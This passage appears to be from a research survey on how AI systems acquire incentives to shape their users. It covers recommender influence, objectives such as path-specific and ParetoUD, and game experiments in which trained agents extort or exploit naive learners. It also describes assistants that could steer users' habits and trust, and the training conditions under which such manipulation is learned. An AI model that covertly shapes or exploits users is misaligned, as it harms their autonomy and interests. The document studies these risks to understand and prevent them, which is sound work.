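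*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person develop differently than she would under an inaction policy, meaning a system that does nothing. This includes side effects. For example, a system rewarded only for being unpredictable would choose at random, and random choices might change people's tastes. If they did, the objective would create an incentive for influence, even though the change in tastes earns no reward.

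The inaction baseline measures the effect of the system's presence, while the frozen-user baseline isolates the behavior that training selected because users learn. Both have practical problems; for instance, it is unclear what a recommender that does nothing would show.

The paper also proves that influence can be optimal in a simple deterministic setting where the person has two possible states and cannot return from the influenced one. If the average reward per step is higher after the influence than under any policy without it, influence is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon. This establishes an incentive to influence the person, but a real system may not act on it.

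Researchers disagree about what makes influence intentional. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system influences something intentionally if it has an incentive to influence it and does so, whatever happens inside the system. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition that requires something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. A recommender that has merely become more likely to show striking items would have intent in the first sense but probably not in the second. An assistant whose operator tells it to make customers dependent may plan to do so, although it didn't learn this from long-horizon returns. Planning is therefore neither necessary for learned shaping nor proof of it.

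### Training without the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to remove a control incentive while leaving the rest of the reward in place. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their path-specific objective scores an action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

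$$\text{score}(a) = U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $U$ is the return, $a$ is the action under consideration, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate state that the default would have produced.

In the habit example, suppose the habit is delicate and the ordinary item is the default. The calculation then holds the habit at 0.5, whatever the system shows. Over two sessions at a discount factor of 0.9, the striking item scores 6 + 7.2 = 13.2 minutes and the ordinary one scores 8 + 7.2 = 15.2. The striking item's true return is 15.45 minutes, but the calculation leaves out the extra 2.25 minutes that came from changing the habit.

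This is close to training on a frozen user, except that the system still responds to people as they really are. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path unless the person ends up in the river for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one.

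Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated recommender. The systems learned from clicks, and the training program periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, which can reward a system for making its users easier to predict. The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but allowed the systems to influence loyalty, on the assumption that it is acceptable for a recommender to build loyalty through good service. Three versions of their objective slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, while loyalty changed about as fast as before.

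Some drift remained, because in this simulation accurate recommendations strengthen existing tastes by themselves. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the side effects it was not trained to produce are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A feed that simply showed her what interests her would radicalise her even without an incentive to do so. The method also needs a causal model of the user, since ordinary experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects over more than one step without further assumptions, and it needs someone to decide which parts of a person are delicate.

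### When shaping is harmful

That last decision is a moral one, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that it can't be reduced to a formula based on rewards alone. An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, while the paper's dynamic-reward version has a separate function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state $\theta$. The cognitive state covers whatever affects a person's judgement, including her beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world.

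In the paper's main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at 100. Over three steps, his ratings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the system exposes him each time, and 30 if it leaves him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will therefore convert him.

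Now change the story and keep the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has energy. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might approve of the nudge for Diana. Yet the two problems are mathematically identical, so any general rule that looks only at their structure must treat them alike. The paper compares eight such objectives:

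| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob and Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system influences both |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The system influences both |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It leaves both alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | It leaves both alone |
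| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | It leaves both alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | It leaves both alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | It depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may lose compared with inaction | It leaves both alone |

Recommenders trained on long-term engagement come closest to maximizing real-time reward, which scores each action by the user's preferences at the time. This objective can favor influence that the user opposes both before and after it changes her. Suppose a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both cases. But over three steps, influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for inaction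 throughout, because the influence raises her ratings of both options.

People often use a system because they want it to change them, so forbidding all influence would also block changes they want. The paper points out that influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. In most of its examples, the objective that forbids influence leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy. Some changes that a system causes are also not a kind of cheating. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* gives the example of a collision alarm, which is meant to make its own predictions wrong by changing how people drive.

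A system rewarded for keeping people as they are can also learn to shape them. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* considers a reward that measures how closely a user's current tastes match her original ones. A recommender trained on it over many sessions could learn to undo changes that came from elsewhere. If a friend introduced her to jazz, the recommender might steer her back to her old tastes, which would be learned shaping. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. Having no incentive to change them is often better, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

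Many writers reserve the word manipulation for hidden influence, but secrecy is an imperfect test. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the system conceals from the user. By this definition, a tutor that explains why it gives hints is teaching, while a video app that builds a habit without telling anyone is a good candidate for manipulation. Yet a language app might quietly repeat the words a learner keeps forgetting, and few learners would object. A casino can describe its methods openly and still do harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats covertness as one of four dimensions, alongside incentives, intent and harm.

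The ParetoUD objective in the table is a cautious rule that allows influence only if every version of the person does at least as well as she would without the system. The paper's example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the system may push Taylor towards either. The rule is too strict for Diana, because her tired self objects to the nudge. A ban on shaping people who object at the time would also rule out a lot of coaching that they asked for in advance.

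For most real systems, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can check the result against something other than the reward. A pupil can sit an exam that the tutor did not set, and a poor result would show that the tutor's hints had failed her, whereas watch time provides no such check.

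## Experiments in which game-playing agents learn to shape learners

Researchers know every payoff in a game, so they can calculate what a shaper gains and what the learner could have earned instead. Several of the experiments ended in extortion, a strategy that theorists found in the prisoner's dilemma ten years before Lu and colleagues trained an agent to use it.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can force an unfair split of the rewards, whatever the other does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that the strategy needs to remember only the outcome of the previous round.

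With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, permanent mutual defection gives each player −2 a round. Call the amount by which a player does better than −2 its surplus. An extortioner with a factor of 3 makes its own average surplus three times the other player's:

$$s_X + 2 = 3\,(s_Y + 2)$$

where $s_X$ is the extortioner's average reward and $s_Y$ is the other player's. The following rule achieves this.

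| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus | Other's surplus | Extortioner's minus three times the other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 2 | −7 | 0.3 |
| Only the other cooperated | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus a tenth of the fourth column. The fourth column is therefore proportional to the change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Its rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too, however the other player behaves, which gives the equation above.

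Against this strategy, a player who always defects gets −2 a round. A player who always cooperates gets −1.57, while the extortioner gets −0.71. Always cooperating is the best reply, as Press and Dyson point out for a player that simply evolves towards higher scores. A larger factor gives the extortioner more, up to a limit. The other player can always secure −2 by defecting, and when it gets exactly −2, the extortioner can get at most −0.5.

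Lu and colleagues note that a player who realises that an extortioner can change its policy might punish it until it does. However, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that people eventually cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones.

### Planning over a hundred updates

Lu and colleagues wanted an agent that could look further ahead than LOLA. In their method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), an agent plays 100 episodes against a learner that updates after each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each outcome of the previous round. The M-FOS agent received both players' probabilities from the previous episode and chose new ones for itself.

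Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two general-purpose optimisers, PPO (a common policy-gradient method) and a genetic algorithm (which tries many random variations of a network and keeps the best). They reported the better of the two results for each opponent.

| Agent playing a naive learner | Agent's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
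| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

LOLA did worse than M-FOS even though it had a perfect model of the learner. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA did worse because it accounts for only the next update, whereas M-FOS could give up reward early to gain more later. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, and the learner's behavior swung back and forth in response.

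The learner's score of −2.14 is below the −2 it could have secured by always defecting, so this outcome is worse for it than extortion. M-FOS exploited the learner's slowness. When M-FOS switched to defection, the learner lost 3 points in every round it still cooperated, and one gradient step was not enough to stop it cooperating.

Lu and colleagues checked this explanation with an opponent that saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and calculated a near-perfect reply, so M-FOS could no longer trick it. M-FOS settled on something close to true extortion and earned −0.71, still well above the −1 of mutual cooperation. An accurate, immediate reply can keep a player from falling below −2, but not from being extorted.

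The choice of optimiser also mattered. Training M-FOS with PPO against a LOLA agent produced only a cooperative outcome, in which M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02. Training it with the genetic algorithm produced an exploitative outcome, in which M-FOS scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09. The game and the opponent were the same, so exploitation was also possible under PPO.

In the Coin Game, M-FOS saw only what had happened in earlier episodes. It did not have access to its opponent's probabilities of cooperating, just as no product has access to its users'. A player gets 1 point for each coin it collects, and if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. M-FOS scored 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25.

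In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to get a lopsided score in this game. A practised agent can grab the coins before a beginner reaches them, leaving the beginner little reward to learn from. That agent would also beat a beginner who never learned, so its score would not be evidence of shaping. Lu and colleagues have better evidence, because their PPO learner increasingly collected coins of its own colour when it played M-FOS.

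### One policy with a lasting memory

M-FOS needs a policy that plays the game and a separate one that guides it. Khan and colleagues merged them into a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Their agent, Shaper, keeps this memory between episodes and clears it only at the end of the trial.

Khan and colleagues tested the trained Shaper on new naive learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 a round and the learners averaged −2.8. Those scores imply that the learners cooperated almost every time while Shaper defected in about nine rounds out of ten.

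In another test, the learner stopped updating after the second episode, which had never happened in training. Shaper averaged −0.8, and a version without memory across episodes averaged −1.25. Shaper switched to constant defection if the learner's final policy was to defect, and exploited the learner if its final policy was to cooperate. Khan and colleagues see this as evidence that Shaper detects when the learner has stopped updating. However, an agent that only tracked the learner's current behaviour might do much the same.

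Shaper did not always need its lasting memory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. In two-round episodes, Shaper won 0.5 a round with its memory and nothing without it. In 100-round episodes, it won 0.5 a round either way, because a long episode can reveal enough about the partner's current policy.

Khan and colleagues also used a larger game in which players walk around a grid and collect tokens that set their chance of cooperating. Early in each trial, Shaper picked up most of the tokens, especially those for defection. This left its partner with cooperation tokens, and the partner earned some reward by using them and learned to cooperate. Shaper's average reward per episode was 22.44 and its partner's was 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. Shaper's role resembles that of a recommender,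 which influences people mostly through the options it gives them.

However, Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies rather than ordinary reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies make random changes to a whole network and move it towards the changes that gave the highest total reward over a trial. In the grid game, M-FOS averaged 15.49 when they trained it this way and 7.42 when they used PPO. Shaper's results therefore show that a broad search can find the incentive to shape learners, but standard methods such as PPO may still miss it.

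*Leading the Pack* tested Shaper in games with three to five players. When only one player used Shaper, it exploited its co-players in all the three-player games but had mixed success in larger ones. That limit may not apply to a product with a million users, since the product usually interacts with each user separately, and each user's experience depends mainly on what the product shows her.

### Language models as shaper and learner

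Garcia Segura and colleagues moved the experiment to language models and used PPO throughout. In their method, ShapeLLM, both players are copies of the small Gemma 2 model. Each reads a description of the game and the moves of the last round, then answers with a single letter. A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds. The learner updates after each episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred during the trial.

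The prisoner's dilemma here has different payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses out, but both suffer badly if neither swerves. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing.

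| Game | Average with two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | What the learner could guarantee itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

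The two versions of the prisoner's dilemma differed only in the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, which was 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The learner's own payoffs were the same in both, but its score rose from 0.10 to 2.86. The shaper's rewards, not the training method, determined whether the learner was better or worse off.

In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, for 1 point each, and the tenth settled on hunting stag. When a shaper was paired with a learner, every pair settled on stag. The shaper had no special reward for helping, but it could get its own 4 points only if the learner hunted stag too.

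Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper did so well only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still ended up with 1.00. In chicken, the better-informed player got 2.60 against 1.38, but this advantage came from the players' initial habits. When different letters stood for the other player's moves, that player's initial habits changed, and the better-informed player got 1.00 against 3.00.

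Extra information within an episode is therefore not enough. But the shaper's memory and return both spanned several episodes, and the better-informed learner's did not, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that a shaper must be able to observe how its opponent changes across episodes. Training a shaper on the same long return but letting it see only the last round's moves would test that conclusion, since a policy gradient can reinforce shaping even when the policy can't observe the opponent's learning.

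Another limitation is that each shaper trained with a single learner, and its final score comes from games against that same learner. The shapers succeeded against learners that started with very different habits, averaging 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, but they had trained against each of those learners too. Khan and colleagues' test on new learners is closer to what happens when someone new starts using a finished product.

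### Why the loser keeps cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma the learner ended with 0.10 points a round, though it could have had at least 1 by always defecting. Unlike Press and Dyson's extortioner, which always gives its victim a reason to cooperate, this shaper gave the learner none. The shaper's score of 3.96 implies that it cooperated in only about 4% of rounds. Even if it always did so in response to the learner's cooperation, the learner would have earned only about 0.12 a round by cooperating, so cooperating was a mistake.

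Garcia Segura and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but their settings suggest that the learner may have defected too rarely to learn that defecting is better. It updates after five parallel games of 20 rounds each, so if it cooperates 99% of the time, it defects only about once between updates. Its training also had no bonus for trying different actions. The researchers ran into the same problem when they reversed the order of the actions in the prompt. Both models then began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs their policies did not change until the researchers added such a bonus.

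The learner could learn to defect, because it did so against another naive learner. The shaper seems to have led it into a habit of cooperating that it then lacked the data to break. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

The learner in matching pennies also earned less than the 0 it could have guaranteed itself by playing at random. Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut its learning rate to a tenth of the usual value because naive learners settled into predictable strategies at the usual rate.

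Shaping in chicken and the stag hunt did not rely on this kind of weakness. If the shaper is going to drive straight, the learner does best to swerve, and if the shaper is going to hunt stag, the learner does best to hunt stag too. Near-total exploitation therefore seems to require a learner that rarely experiments, but even a learner that always finds its best reply can end up in the outcome the shaper prefers. A person who occasionally tried a different app or ignored an assistant's advice would be harder to exploit than the learner in the prisoner's dilemma. She might still adopt the way of working that suited the assistant best, if that was also her best option once the assistant had settled on its behaviour.

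### Adapting within a single game

The learners so far have changed through updates to their parameters between episodes. Weis and colleagues studied a partner that adapts during a game while its parameters stay fixed. They first trained an agent on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against many different simple opponents, each with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Without being told which opponent it was facing, the agent learned to work out the opponent's policy from the first few moves and then play the best reply. This is in-context learning, in which a network changes its behaviour because of what is in its memory.

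Weis and colleagues then fixed that agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort its partner by leading it to treat cooperation as the best reply, and then taking the larger share.

The partner's parameters were fixed, but its learning state changed with every round, so it was not equivalent to a frozen user. For the same reason, the new agent didn't need a trial made up of several episodes. Teaching its partner something in round 10 could earn the agent more reward in round 20 of the same game, so an ordinary return over one game was enough to reinforce the teaching.

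This makes the experiment the closest game analogue of a user who adapts within one conversation. A user who asks for help with a report may notice after three replies that the assistant does better when she accepts its outline, and stop proposing her own. Training on whole conversations could reward the assistant for causing this change, just as the return over one game rewarded the new agent.

How far ahead agents had to look in such training depended partly on the method. Weis and colleagues used A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, in which each further round into the future reduced a reward's weight by 1%. They also used their own method, PPI, which trains a network to predict how games unfold, simulates the next 15 rounds for each possible action, and favours the actions that turn out better. Looking 15 rounds ahead was enough for PPI to learn extortion, presumably because the partner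 adapted so quickly.

In this version of the game, each player gets 1 point a round for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, more than its partner but less than each would have earned if both had always cooperated. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25, which leaves at most 0.5 for its partner. Weis and colleagues note that its play was irregular and may have exploited quirks of that particular partner. If so, it learned a narrower skill than extortion, which might not work on other partners.

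### How mutual extortion can end in cooperation

If two extortioners with fixed strategies play each other and each is set to take three times the other's surplus, the only possible surplus for both is zero, and they defect forever. But when Weis and colleagues trained two of their PPI extortioners against each other, the pair ended up cooperating.

The difference is that these agents could still be influenced. Within a game, each agent rewarded the other for cooperating, and each responded by cooperating more. Training then reinforced the more cooperative play because it earned both agents more. Pairs of A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later went back to defecting, which Weis and colleagues attributed to unstable training.

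Lu and colleagues had already found cooperation between two shapers, but only with a carefully planned training schedule. Their M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners at first, then played each other increasingly often. By the end, they mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 a round. Meulemans and colleagues introduced a policy-gradient method called COALA-PG because simpler estimates can miss the shaping signal. They also argued that the mix of opponents is essential, because agents benefit from learning to extort naive learners but do better to give up extortion when they face other shapers.

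Weis and colleagues got the same result without a schedule or a separate class of naive learners. Each agent played half its games against another agent in training and half against the random simple opponents, again without being told which it was facing. Both PPI and A2C agents ended up cooperating with each other. They all treated their co-players as part of the environment and maximised only their own reward.

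Two changes to this setup each led to mutual defection:

- **No simple opponents.** The agents trained only against each other, so they had no variety of partners to adapt to.
- **Known opponents.** The agents learned at the start of each game whether they faced another learning agent or a simple opponent, and in the latter case they also saw its probabilities of cooperating.

In both cases, the agents had little reason to learn to infer a partner's strategy during play. An agent that doesn't adapt to its partner can't be shaped during the game, and this removed the pressure that had pushed both sides towards cooperation.

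This is encouraging for two programs that can shape each other, but less so for a user and an assistant. The programs cooperated because each could gain by steering the other and had enough practice to learn how. A company can train its assistant on millions of conversations, while a user has only her own to learn from. She is more like the partner with fixed parameters, which adapted well to whatever it faced and was extorted as a result.

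### What the games provide

Each experiment gave its shaper some help that a commercial system might not have.

| Experiment | Help for the shaper | What a product might have instead |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, by Lu and colleagues | A direct view of the learner's policy in the matrix games, and exact average rewards | Clicks or messages, with noisy rewards |
| Shaper, by Khan and colleagues | A search over many complete trials, each with a fresh learner | One history per user, which nobody can restart |
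| ShapeLLM, by Garcia Segura and colleagues | A single learner that updates on schedule, and a return that covers all its updates | Many kinds of users who learn at irregular times, and returns that may stop after each reply |
| In-context extortion, by Weis and colleagues | A partner that adapts in the same way in every training game, with a reward after each round | Users who adapt in different ways, and perhaps one rating at the end |

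M-FOS worked in the Coin Game without access to the learner's policy, and Weis and colleagues' agents needed neither a schedule of updates nor a return over several games. No experiment removed all of these aids at once.

The learners also could not leave. A naive learner that gets 0.10 points a round has to play the next round anyway, whereas a user can close the app. If she does, the system loses any later reward from her, so optimizing over a long horizon can also discourage the kind of exploitation that ShapeLLM learned. This protection is weaker if she can't easily leave or doesn't notice that she is doing badly.

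## When ordinary training misses the shaping signal

In the game experiments, the shaper had a long return and a partner who stayed for the whole trial. A product's training may lack both. Ordinary training can teach a system to steer its users only if the credit window outlasts the users' learning, the data track the same people while they learn, and the effect is large enough to detect despite noise and delay. To steer different people differently, the system's policy also needs some record of their past sessions. A training set-up can fail to meet any of these conditions by accident.

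### A window longer than the learning

Discounting can shorten the credit window. In the habit example with unlimited sessions, steering raises the return if the discount factor per session exceeds 0.57 for a user who learns at $a = 0.5$, or 0.93 for one who learns at $a = 0.05$. If a company uses a factor of 0.99 per video and people watch fifty videos a session, the factor per session is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, so training favours steering the fast learner but not the slow one. Training would favour steering both only if the factor per video exceeded about 0.9986.

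Training programs usually mark the end of an episode with a "done" signal, and the return excludes any reward after it. If each visit counts as an episode, the return leaves out all rewards from later visits, whatever the discount factor. Meulemans and colleagues had their program ignore these signals between games when they trained shapers.

The standard practice of rewarding language models for single replies shortens the window further, because the return excludes even the user's next message. If a reply annoys her a little but teaches her to ask clearer questions, the reward reflects only the annoyance.

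However, a short return can still contain information about the distant future if the reward is a forecast. *DMRL* (2026) describes advertising systems in which the long-term reward arrives days after a change, too late to optimise directly. It uses a module to predict that reward from short-term signals and the change itself. A recommender trained on such forecasts could be rewarded today for encouraging a habit that increases reward next week, if the forecasts capture the link between the habit and the later reward.

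### The same person, still learning

Training can credit an action for what happens in a later session only if the data link both sessions to the same person. If a program shuffles the sessions of different people, the minutes in later sessions are unrelated to the earlier action, and their contribution averages to zero.

Mixing up even a few users' sessions can change what training learns. Over two sessions at a discount factor of 0.9, the striking item loses 2 minutes at first and gains 2.25 later. If one in eight second sessions is mislabeled and really belongs to another user picked at random, the average gain in the data falls to about 1.97 minutes, and training drops the item.

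Leaving out users who quit can also create a false signal. Suppose the striking item drives away one user in ten. Its average return is then about 14.5 minutes, below the 15.2 from ordinary items. But if the company trains only on users who came back, the average in its data is 15.45 minutes, and training favours the striking item.

The user must also learn within the period the return covers. A simulated user who starts afresh in every conversation leaves nothing to shape from one conversation to the next. Meulemans and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players pick apples and clean a polluted river. Naive learners starting from scratch would have needed too many episodes to become competent within one trial, so the researchers gave them a different starting point.

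### Noise and delay

When a user changes slowly, any single action has little effect on her. For a recommender that plans over long horizons, the best action is therefore only slightly better than the alternatives, and errors in the system's estimate of the user's hidden state can easily outweigh that difference (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019, *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*).

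Their remedy is temporal abstraction, treating a run of several actions as one decision so that their effects add up. In the habit example with $a = 0.05$, one striking item lengthens the next session by a quarter of a minute. If session lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, a company would need about 12,800 users in each group for that difference to be twice its standard error. Ten striking items in ten successive sessions lengthen the eleventh by 2 minutes, so about 200 users in each group would be enough. Engineers might adopt such a method simply to plan better over long periods, but it would also make shaping easier to learn, for the same reason.

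Delay makes it harder to tell which action caused a change. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a synthetic recommendation task in which the context depends on an average over recent actions, with effects lasting up to 28 steps. According to the paper, many reinforcement learning methods would probably fail to isolate the action behind a particular change. A policy gradient would still be right on average, but it would need a lot of data to separate each action's effect from those of its neighbours.

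### What memory adds

A system can steer everyone the same way without remembering any individual. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, agents with a one-round memory learned to extort naive learners. Press and Dyson's formula for extortion closely matched the policies from 64 training runs but fit random policies poorly.

Memory can help a system when its users differ. Suppose half of an app's users learn at $a = 0.5$ and half never form a habit. With unlimited sessions and a discount factor of 0.9, each striking item gains about 2.09 minutes overall from a user who learns and loses 2 minutes from one who doesn't. The average gain is 0.05 minutes, so a system without memory does best to show the item to everyone. A system that could use memory to tell the two groups apart would show it only to the learners, raising the average gain across all users to 1.05 minutes.

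If slightly fewer than 49% of users formed habits, the system without memory would stop steering anyone, while the system with memory would keep steering the users who responded. Records of past sessions can therefore make shaping worthwhile in a population where steering everyone would lose minutes.

Garcia Segura and colleagues concluded that a shaper must observe how its opponent changes, and this applies to the tailored kind of shaping described here. Such shaping can also depend on when the agent exploits the learner. When Meulemans and colleagues gave their agents a memory of the whole trial, the agents first led naive learners to defect less and then exploited them towards the end. An agent that saw only the last round couldn't tell the beginning of a trial from the end.

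### When a learner pools several games

Ordinary training can give too little weight to shaping, even with a long return and a persistent learner. This happens when the learner plays several games at once and combines them into a single update, as most reinforcement learners do.

Suppose a user has sixteen sessions with a system in parallel and then forms one impression from their average. In the habit example, showing the striking item shortens its own session by 2 minutes and would lengthen the next one by 2.5 minutes if the user learned from that session alone. Because the impression averages sixteen sessions, the item instead adds 2.5/16, or about 0.16 minutes, to each of the next sixteen. The total gain is still 2.5 minutes, which exceeds the 2 minutes lost, so the item is still worth showing.

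A program that treats the sixteen sessions as separate runs compares the loss of 2 minutes with the gain of 0.16 in the same run, so it learns to avoid the item. In general, if the learner pools $B$ games, an action's effect on any later game shrinks as $1/B$, while its effect on the current game stays the same.

COALA-PG, the method of Meulemans and colleagues, corrects this. It maximises the shaper's total reward over the trial, averaged over the $B$ games, and its gradient is

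$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^b\mid h_t^b)\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=t}^{e(t)} r_k^b + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\sum_{k>e(t)} r_k^{b'}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ index the parallel games, $h_t^b$ is the history of game $b$ up to step $t$, and $e(t)$ is the last step of the current episode. The first sum in the large brackets covers rewards from the rest of the current episode, only in the game where the action took place. The action cannot affect the other games before the learner updates, so their rewards in that episode would only add noise. After the update, the same changed learner plays in every game, so the second sum covers later rewards in all of them.

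Meulemans and colleagues compared this formula with two others. The uncorrected policy gradient credits an action only with later rewards in its own game, then averages over the games. The M-FOS rule averages later rewards over all the games, as COALA-PG does, but it doesn't divide the current episode's reward by $B$. The example with sixteen sessions gives these average weights:

| Training rule | From the current session | From later sessions | Total weight on the striking item |
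|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | −0.125 | +0.156 | +0.031 |
| M-FOS rule | −2 | +0.156 | −1.844 |
| Uncorrected gradient | −0.125 | +0.010 | −0.115 |

The true gain is half a minute, and COALA-PG's weight is one sixteenth of that. The method adds up these small weights over all the games, so the signal doesn't disappear when $B$ is large. The other two rules give the wrong sign, and with these numbers two parallel sessions would be enough to cause this.

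### What happened in training

Meulemans and colleagues tested the three rules on the same recurrent network in the prisoner's dilemma. Each trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, and the naive learner pooled 16 parallel games before each update. When trained only against naive learners, COALA-PG agents learned to extort them, while M-FOS agents defected from the start and earned less. The uncorrected gradient gave results identical to those of M-FOS.

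The researchers then trained groups of shapers in which each met a naive learner three quarters of the time and another shaper the rest of the time. The COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, while agents trained with the other two rules learned to defect against each other. Gradient measurements supported the expected explanation that, under those two rules, later episodes contributed almost nothing to the gradient compared with the current episode.

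This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' success with M-FOS in the same game. Their agents had simple policies and exact average rewards, while the comparison used a neural network that learned from sampled games. Meulemans and colleagues also had to reconstruct the M-FOS rule from published code, because the original paper doesn't explain how the rule handles parallel games.

A learner that misses the shaping signal can still respond to another agent's shaping. When the researchers trained COALA-PG agents together with M-FOS agents, the agents averaged about 0.85 points per round, close to the 1 point they would each earn from constant mutual cooperation.

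Some learners gained from this influence. In CleanUp-lite, a player can also "zap" the other player, freezing it for a few steps. COALA-PG agents led naive partners to zap less and do more of the cleaning. The partners did more than their share of the cleaning, but they still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other rules, because a cleaner river produces more apples.

### One user, many chats or a whole population

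When $B = 1$, there is only one game to average over, so the two sums in COALA-PG combine into the total reward after the action, and the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient. A single user who has one conversation at a time resembles this case, so ordinary training on a long return needs no correction for her, however many consecutive sessions she has.

Someone who runs many chats in parallel is closer to the case of a large $B$. An office worker might open ten conversations with an assistant in a morning and decide at lunch how far to trust it. If the company treats each conversation as a separate history, training will undervalue whatever the assistant did to earn that trust. Joining the worker's chats into one history, in the order they happened, would restore the full later reward, but the estimate would be noisy because every action that morning would share credit for the afternoon's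 reward.

A population can resemble either case, depending on how people learn. If each user learns only from her own sessions, a million users are a million separate cases with $B = 1$, and the population's size causes no dilution. If users learn from each other through reviews or news stories, one conversation has a tiny effect on an impression that everyone shares. The benefit of a good reputation then appears mostly in other people's sessions, so training that follows each user separately would miss nearly all of it, even if the return covered years.

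### How much experience shaping takes

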